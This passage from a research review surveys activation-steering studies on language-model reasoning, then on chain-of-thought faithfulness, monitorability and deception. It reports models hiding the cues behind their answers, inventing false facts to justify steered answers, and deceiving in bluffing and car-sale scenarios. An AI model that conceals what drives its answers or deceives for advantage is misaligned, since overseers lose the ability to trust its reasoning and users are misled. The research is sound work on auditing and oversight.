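Sinii and colleagues trained their constant vectors while letting the model write complete new solutions, and accuracy rose. But part of the gain came from generic changes such as starting with "To", so a constant vector can improve accuracy without containing a general direction for correctness.

### An edit that specifies the state

An edit can change a calculation quite precisely if the researcher knows what the new intermediate result should be. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. The visible bits depend only on which moves occur, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. The game had two versions, with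 different rules for updating the hidden bit.

The researchers first let the model read a correct record of the states so far. At the token for the current hidden bit, they then added the average activation for the opposite value minus the average for the current value. They computed both averages using only examples with the same visible bits, and kept only 16 dimensions of the difference. The written token stayed the same, so the text could still give the hidden bit as 1 while the activation represented 0.

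If the edit worked, the model should apply the next move to the edited state, not the written one. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the game and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. In a second model family, the corresponding figures were 93% and 94%. Changing the next move while keeping the edit changed the result to match, so the edit didn't just push the model toward a particular answer.

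The edit is linear, and the effect needed only one or two dimensions. This matters for ChainSearch because Nwadike and colleagues suggest that correctness may require nonlinear methods. Shih and colleagues show that a model can instead store its intermediate results along ordinary directions but need a different edit for each problem.

This approach requires knowing the right intermediate result in advance. It is also much easier to flip one bit in a model trained to write that bit down than to correct a half-finished proof. A version for ChainSearch would replace the model's internal record of one set of numbers with another and check whether the model's next move uses the new numbers. That would show whether editing this record can steer the small model, even though editing its correctness signal can't.

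### Do later steps undo the edit?

Even if an edit improves one step, the model might return to its original line of reasoning, because a long solution contains many chances to recalculate the same thing.

There is strong evidence that models recover from changes to their text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* tested nine reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve, and on science and logic problems. The researchers cut each solution off at one of five points, changed it in one of seven ways, and had the model finish it eight times. The changes included a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of an answer to another question. In most settings, the models still solved nearly all problems in at least five of the eight attempts. Two 32-billion-parameter models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five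 wrong steps, with a chance to reason between steps.

In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the original equation. After most of the changes, the model expressed doubt more often, then returned to its usual level within about five sentences. Rewriting the solution so far in a more assertive style reduced doubt instead, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than the other changes, even though the meaning stayed the same. A vector that suppresses checking could therefore also remove the model's means of recovering from a bad edit.

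Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found a similar redundancy. They deleted a single sentence from a solution, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with an average from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the model could still get the answer from the remaining sentences.

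To find which sentences in a solution matter, researchers first cut each solution at the point where the model could already give the correct answer. They then removed many of the remaining sentences at once and checked whether the model could still answer. On MATH-500, 18% to 31% of the sentences left after the cut were enough, depending on the model. Probes on the activations could tell important sentences from removable ones before the model wrote the sentences that followed. Their accuracy was around 80% or more, compared with 50% for guessing and at most 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the text. A steering method could use such a probe to decide which steps to edit, but nobody has tested whether edits at important steps have a greater effect.

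Both studies started from correct solutions, so they show that a model can keep a right answer despite a harmful change, but not that it will undo a helpful change to a wrong solution. The same redundancy might preserve a mistake that several sentences repeat, but a single sign error that nothing else depends on could be easy to fix. Activation edits also differ from text edits because they can leave the words unchanged, which gives the model no visible change to correct.

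In ChainSearch, the problem arose at the edited move itself, so later steps can't explain the whole failure. The researchers also checked the first set of numbers after each edit, before the model could undo it, and steering didn't consistently make the target reachable from those numbers either.

### Copying activations from a chain of thought

The best evidence that activations contain information that can help a model comes from copying them between runs. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems step by step and recorded the activations. They then took the activations from every token of the solution, in about half of the layers, and patched them one at a time into the last token of a prompt that asked for only a final answer.

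At least one copied activation led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. Without copying, Llama got 8.7% right when it answered directly and 84.6% with a chain of thought, while Qwen got 19.8% and 89.2%. Copying therefore produced correct answers to most of the problems that the models had got wrong with a chain of thought.

In one such problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the task is to find the total. In its chain of thought, the model multiplied 200 by 0.145 instead of 1.45 and got 229. When the researchers copied the activation at the word "find" in layer 13, the model calculated 90 extra pears, 290 pears, and a total of 490.

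The 99.5% figure counts a problem as solved if any copy works, so it could be high even if individual copies rarely succeeded. A 150-token solution gives about 2,400 copies, and if each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would work 99% of the time. The share of copies that succeed is more informative, and it averaged 12.6% on problems where Llama's chain of thought had failed.

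The content of the copied vectors also matters. When copies that had worked in Llama were replaced with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still gave the right answer. With less noise mixed in, so that each vector kept a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the original, 67% did.

But the copied activation doesn't necessarily contain the answer. In George's problem, the model wrote out a new solution after the copy, despite the instruction to answer directly. Responses of this kind were the most successful overall, with 62.5% correct, compared with 10.8% of responses that gave only a final number. A copied activation may mainly contain an understanding of the problem and an instruction to work through it, which would give the model a second attempt. The study doesn't compare copying with sampling another chain of thought. If new samples fixed as many of the failed problems, there would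 be little reason to think the activations contained the solution.

Copying also avoids the main difficulty with a fixed vector, since each activation comes from the same problem the model is trying to solve. The results are therefore compatible with ChainSearch, because activations can carry useful information about George's pears even if no direction improves arithmetic in general. Using this method for control would still require a way to choose a copy. Mehrafarin and colleagues know which copies worked only because they have the correct answers.

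### Large pushes and changing effects

Even when steering succeeds, it may not recreate the activations that the model uses without steering. Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts containing solved examples of a task. One task was translating English words into Spanish. The prompt gave ten examples with the translations mixed up, and the researchers checked whether the vector could still make the model translate the next word correctly.

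In Llama, the vector was 26 times as long as the typical actual difference between activations for prompts with correct examples and prompts with mixed-up ones. In Qwen, which had to put verbs into the past tense, it was 77 times as long. The table shows how much each edit favored the right answer, as a percentage of the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

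| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activation | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector at natural length | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Function vector at full length | 54.4 | 82.4 |
| Random direction, or other comparison vectors, at the same full length | 17.5 to 66.5 | −31.6 to 8.5 |

The vectors worked only at lengths far beyond what the model normally produces at that layer. In Qwen, three comparison vectors also did better than the function vector. A researcher who tested only the function vector could easily have concluded that Qwen has a special direction for the past tense. The study covers one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it doesn't show how common this is.

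Hewitt (2026) gives a more extreme example in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single vector that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that steer toward different tasks, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

These results contradict two common assumptions: that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. DynaSteer relies on similar assumptions, since it pushes harder when an activation is further from the correct average and adds up directions from several groups. If the effect of a direction changes with its strength, doubling the push might have a different effect instead of correcting a larger error.

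One objection is that Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, while a mean difference comes from the model's own activations. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is also an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that trained vectors steer better. He asks critics to define a natural vector in a way that excludes his examples, which shifts some of the burden of proof to them. His experiments prove that such vectors exist, but they don't show how often researchers will find one by accident. Sun and colleagues' vector for solution length had a smooth effect over a wide range of strengths, so some directions are predictable enough to use. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but thinks researchers should test each one.

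### Why DynaSteer could succeed where ChainSearch failed

The two studies differ in almost every part of the method:

| | ChainSearch study | DynaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 million parameters, trained only on one game | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general text |
| Directions | One for all games | One for each group of similar differences |
| Strength | Fixed | Larger for activations further below the correct average |
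| Timing | At set points in the solution | At early, uncertain sentences |
| Result of an edit | Paired counts of repairs and breakages | Total scores |
| Control | Random attention heads, reversed direction | No random directions |

Some of these differences probably matter little. In DynaSteer's ablations, Qwen3-1.7B kept most of its gain on MATH-500 when the uncertainty rule, the grouping or the Fisher direction was removed individually. None of these differences alone can explain the whole conflict, though several together might.

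Grouping fits the argument about agreement because differences within a group point in more similar directions. Each group's average should therefore be closer to the change an individual sentence needs. Comparing c within DynaSteer's groups with c across all its examples would test this.

The difference between the models seems a more likely explanation. A language model trained on general text can approach a problem in many ways, such as writing out an intermediate quantity, looking for an identity, or using a decimal approximation. Some of these habits work better than others on most problems, and a fixed vector could make the better ones more common. The ChainSearch model has learned one rigid format and little else, so once it writes valid moves, its remaining task is to choose the right numbers, which a fixed vector can't do for every game.

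If this is right, both results could be accurate, and DynaSteer's directions might represent a habit that is more common in successful solutions, rather than correctness itself. Even that is uncertain without a comparison with random vectors.

Further tests on ChainSearch's 3-million-parameter model would take little compute. A researcher could run the full DynaSteer method on it, including groups, adaptive strength and rollback, and test all 16,114 held-out games instead of 256. If about 3% of the answers changed, the standard error of the net gain would be around 0.14 percentage points, small enough to detect an improvement of half a point. A researcher could also apply ChainSearch's controls to Qwen3-1.7B by reversing DynaSteer's directions in one run, using random directions in another, and counting the answers repaired and broken in each. If the reversed directions broke many more answers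 than the random ones, and the original directions repaired many more, there would be much better evidence that DynaSteer's signal is useful for control.

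## Editing reasoning to make it more faithful or better aligned

A program can check whether a steered model solved an algebra problem, but checking whether the chain of thought gives the real reason for an answer is much harder, because nobody has a record of the real reason to compare it with. People still want to check this because they hope that reading a model's reasoning will let them catch it cheating or misleading its users.

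A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a step as faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and that content helps cause the output. They distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can detect some behavior from the model's text. In one of their tests, GPT-5.4 read 22 responses and correctly identified every one in which misleading advice had changed the answer. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the test doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful.

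An edit can make a model's written reasoning more faithful to its computation in two ways. It can make the model mention an influence it would have left out, or it can make the answer depend more on what the model has written.

### Steering a model to mention a cue

Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a cue in a question. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) added one of four cues to multiple-choice questions, each pointing to a wrong answer. One was the sentence "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C." The others were metadata listing the wrong answer, grading code that accepted only that answer, and a tip obtained through unauthorized access.

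Models often follow such cues without mentioning them. One explanation, from *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, is that sentences in a chain of thought generally serve a purpose, and mentioning the cue may not help the model reach an answer. Training could also teach models not to mention such cues.

Nguyen and colleagues built steering vectors in four ways:

- the mean difference between responses that mentioned the cue and responses that didn't, with GPT-5 nano doing the labeling
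- the mean difference between template texts that mention the cue and ones that ignore it
- a vector trained to make the model mention that particular cue
- a vector trained to make the model write that it will consider the hints in the problem, without naming any cue

They scaled each vector to length 1, multiplied it by 5, and added it at one layer to every token the model generated. They tested Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, and only Gemma-3 12B, the largest, mentioned the cues reliably more often. The table shows the results for Gemma-3 12B with the professor cue and the first kind of vector. "Hidden use" is the share of responses choosing the cued answer that never mention the cue.

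| Test | Started mentioning the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Hidden use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% → 5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% → 23% |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% → 37% |

The gain on MMLU is convincing because it comes from 160 questions and all four kinds of vector produced gains of 24 to 28 points. On GPQA, the gain is smaller than its margin of error, and the edit removed almost as many mentions as it added.

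Comparisons with earlier work need to count both kinds of change. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) reports that steering recovered up to 46% of unfaithful responses, with side effects below 5%. A recovery rate leaves out responses that were already faithful. In the GPQA test, 45% of the unsteered responses didn't mention the professor. Steering made about half of those mention the professor, but it also removed the mention from 29% of the responses that had one.

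The size of the effect depended mainly on which test Nguyen and colleagues applied a vector to, rather than which test they built it from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard had no effect on those tests but made the model mention hints more often on GPQA. This could mean that the vectors all strengthen a general tendency to mention influences. But for one GPQA hint, the trained vectors were nearly at right angles to the mean-difference vectors. If such different directions have similar effects, a random one might work too, but they report no test with random vectors. They also didn't try asking the model to mention any hints it noticed.

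### Why probe accuracy didn't predict the effect

Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict whether a response would mention the cue, and they steered at the layer where the probe worked best. A better probe didn't mean a larger effect. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, the grading-code cue had the highest AUROC (0.66) and the smallest gain (1 point), while the unauthorized tip had an AUROC of 0.64 and a gain of 18 points. The AUROCs for the four cues are too close together to show much of a trend, so the comparison between models is more informative. On MMLU, the probes' average AUROC was higher in the 4B model (0.84) and the 9B model (0.89) than in the 12B model (0.82), yet steering hardly changed how often the two smaller models mentioned the professor.

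The probes also had too little data. Each activation contains at least 2,560 numbers, more than there were training examples, so every probe could separate its training data perfectly even if it had found nothing real. The researchers then used the test data to pick the best layer, which inflates the reported AUROC. They chose layer 3 for BIG-Bench Hard, layer 10 for MMLU and layer 15 for GPQA. The large effect on MMLU could therefore come from the layer instead of the questions, and steering at the same layer on all three tests would help separate the two.

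### Side effects and use of the cue

Steering mostly didn't make the model follow bad advice more often, which could have happened if it increased mentions by drawing the model's attention to the cue. Across the four cues on GPQA, Gemma-3 12B chose the cued answer 71% of the time without steering and 70% with it, while hidden use fell from 48% to 42%. On MMLU, the share of cued answers rose slightly, from 32% to 35%.

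Choosing the cued answer is a reasonable proxy for using the cue, since 76% to 87% of the models' wrong answers were the cued option, far more than if errors were spread evenly. But this proxy misses cases where the cue influenced the reasoning and the model chose a different answer.

Changes in accuracy were small and went in both directions. The largest drop was 7 points, for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, where steering worked best. The 3-point rise in cued answers accounts for less than half of that drop. The rate of degenerate responses, such as ones that loop or become incoherent, rose by 2 to 3 points on average. Nguyen and colleagues had excluded questions with degenerate unsteered responses, so some increase was almost inevitable.

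### Making the answer depend on a written step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure whether each step of a chain of thought affects the answer. They change the numbers in a step by up to 3, make the model answer immediately, and see how much its confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

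TTS = ½ ( |p(C, s) − p(C, s′)| + |p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)| )

Here p is the probability of the original answer, C is the earlier steps, s is the step being tested, and C′ and s′ are the versions with changed numbers.

Suppose a step repeats a sum from earlier in the solution. Changing this step might lower the model's confidence only from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, because the first copy of the sum is still there. When the earlier steps are changed too, the same edit might lower confidence from 0.60 to 0.10. The score averages the two drops, giving ½(0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26, whereas the first drop alone would suggest that the step hardly matters.

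Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% in Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy in the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron3-Super.

A low score doesn't prove that the model was only pretending to reason. In one example, the model simplifies a trigonometric expression and then checks the result. Changing the numbers turns the check into nonsense without changing the model's confidence, but a careful student would ignore the nonsense too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that backtracking and sudden realizations in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B occurred almost exclusively in responses where probes detected a large shift in the answer the model favored, which is a reason to take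 some of these steps seriously. The two findings are compatible, because a response can contain a real change of mind as well as many steps that don't matter.

To build a steering vector, Zhao and colleagues took the average activation at the end of steps scoring at least 0.9 and subtracted the average for steps scoring 0. They then added or subtracted this vector at every token of a single step, in two tests:

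- In the engagement test, the model gets the right answer despite a step with wrong numbers. Adding the vector succeeds if the answer becomes wrong.
- In the disengagement test, the wrong numbers have misled the model. Subtracting the vector succeeds if the answer becomes right.

These are the success rates on MATH, using a vector from AMC problems and the best layer for each method:

| Model | Engagement | Random vector | Disengagement | Random vector |
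|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The evidence for engagement is good, at least in the Qwen and Nemotron models. The disengagement effect is less specific, because random vectors often produced it too. Disturbing a misleading step's activations in any way may make the step harder for the model to use. The engagement test counts any wrong answer as a success. Checking whether the new answer matches the one the altered numbers imply would show whether the model followed the step.

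The vector seems to work partly through attention. Adding it increased attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32%. But multiplying the attention by 100 at one layer caused fewer engagement flips in eight of nine combinations of model and test, so attention is probably not the whole mechanism.

The most useful result is that the vector can make a model use a correct check it would otherwise ignore. Zhao and colleagues gave models a solution with errors in the early steps and a correct check afterwards, and selected cases where the model still answered wrongly. Adding the vector to the check fixed about 51% of these answers at the best layer. Using it in practice would require knowing which steps are correct, since the same vector also makes a model follow a bad step.

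### Directions from during and after the reasoning

A small, informal experiment suggests that it matters where in a response a direction is computed. The researcher fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B to write irrelevant reasoning and then answer grade-school math problems correctly, and the model kept almost all of its accuracy. The researcher then subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's, once at the start of the reasoning and once just after it ended. The researcher called both results misalignment directions, although the fine-tuned behavior was useless reasoning rather than harmful conduct.

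Subtracting the direction taken from the start of the reasoning made the reasoning relevant again, and subtracting enough of it erased the effect of the fine-tuning. Subtracting the direction taken from after the reasoning made the final answer less helpful and more like the irrelevant reasoning before it, the opposite of what the researcher expected. Adding this second direction made the model try harder to answer, but it didn't produce a coherent answer.

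The researcher hypothesizes that the later direction controls how closely the answer follows the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model two skills, writing irrelevant text and then ignoring it. The later direction would represent the second skill, so without it the model would continue from its own irrelevant text.

The experiment took a couple of days, and the steered text was often repetitive or ungrammatical. The directions had little or no effect on the original model, so they may reflect this fine-tuning more than reasoning in general.

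### When the words and the computation come apart

An edit can change a model's answer while the model writes a false explanation for it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They computed the mean difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers at the last token before the reasoning began. This direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where models benefited most from writing out their reasoning.

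Adding the direction while the model reasoned often changed a correct answer to a wrong one, usually far more often than adding a random direction did. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The model's explanation didn't mention the added direction, which caused the new answer.

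Cox and colleagues also applied the edit at the final answer, so some of the mismatched conclusions may come from the edit directly changing the answer token. Stopping the edit just before the answer would test this. They had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

The Messi example also shows why a written step can affect the answer without being faithful. The false claim may well have led the model to its conclusion, but it hides what led the model to make it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues likewise found, in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, that a chain of thought can influence a model's prediction without being faithful. A high True-Thinking Score therefore shows that a step influenced the answer, but not that the step is faithful.

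Mentioning a cue doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful either. In their study of misleading authority cues, Li, Ma and colleagues found that 73% of selected responses mentioned the cue. They made seven attempts to locate where in the model the cue acted, but none identified a specific place, so they couldn't check whether the mentions matched the computation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also leaves this unchecked.

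On MMLU, steering made Gemma-3 12B mention the cue more often whether or not it chose the cued answer. Among responses that chose the cued answer, the share mentioning the cue rose from 69% to 95%. The overall rates imply a rise from about 59% to 86% among the other responses. The gap stayed at about 10 points, which suggests that mentions didn't become a better guide to whether the model used the cue, as they should have if steering had made it more faithful. A mention can still be accurate if the model considered the cue and rejected it, but the labels don't distinguish this from relying on it.

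A stricter test would run every question with and without the cue. A faithful edit should make the model report relying on the cue when, and only when, removing the cue changes the answer. The test should also include influences that the researchers didn't use to build the vector.

### Steering away from deception

Behavior is easier to check than faithfulness, because researchers can often define bad behavior by what the model does. Researchers have tried steering models away from deception, in addition to REACT's early edit to make models refuse harmful requests. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put models in five situations where deception gives them an advantage, such as a card game with bluffing and the sale of a car with hidden defects. A program can use the actual cards or defects to label each response, without relying on the model's explanation.

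To find where a model commits to deceiving, they sampled 50 rollouts after selected sentences and measured how often each set ended in deception. They counted a jump of more than 30 percentage points as a commitment. They then selected 32 attention heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using only data from the card game, and calculated the difference between the heads' average activations on honest and deceptive sentences.

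Merrill and Srivastava added this direction for 50 tokens, starting just before the model would have committed. Deception fell in all five situations, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. The effect is modest, and they tested only ten starting points per situation in one small model. They suggest that longer steering could do more, since the model can return to deception once the edit stops. Some of the labels are also crude. In a maze game, any advice that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model is just bad at mazes.

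### The case for using these edits

An auditor can use an edit to look for problems without assuming that the steered model is honest. If the model starts mentioning a professor's advice, the auditor can remove the advice and see whether the answer changes. Checking a false lead takes one more run, and without the edit a hidden influence might go unnoticed. The fall in hidden use from 31% to 5% on MMLU is therefore useful to an auditor even if many of the new mentions are irrelevant.

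Results from steering ordinary responses toward honesty give some reason to expect larger effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that steering reduced the rate of dishonesty by 60% on MASK, a test in which models are told to be dishonest. In a model that had become more dishonest after training on bad data, steering raised the honesty score from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%. The researchers propose using steering in audits before release, to reveal behavior that a model acquired in training but wouldn't otherwise disclose.

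Nguyen and colleagues point out that training a model to produce better-looking reasoning can teach it to hide relevant information in its chain of thought. Steering avoids this risk because it leaves the weights unchanged, and an auditor can switch off the edit to compare the model's responses with and without it.
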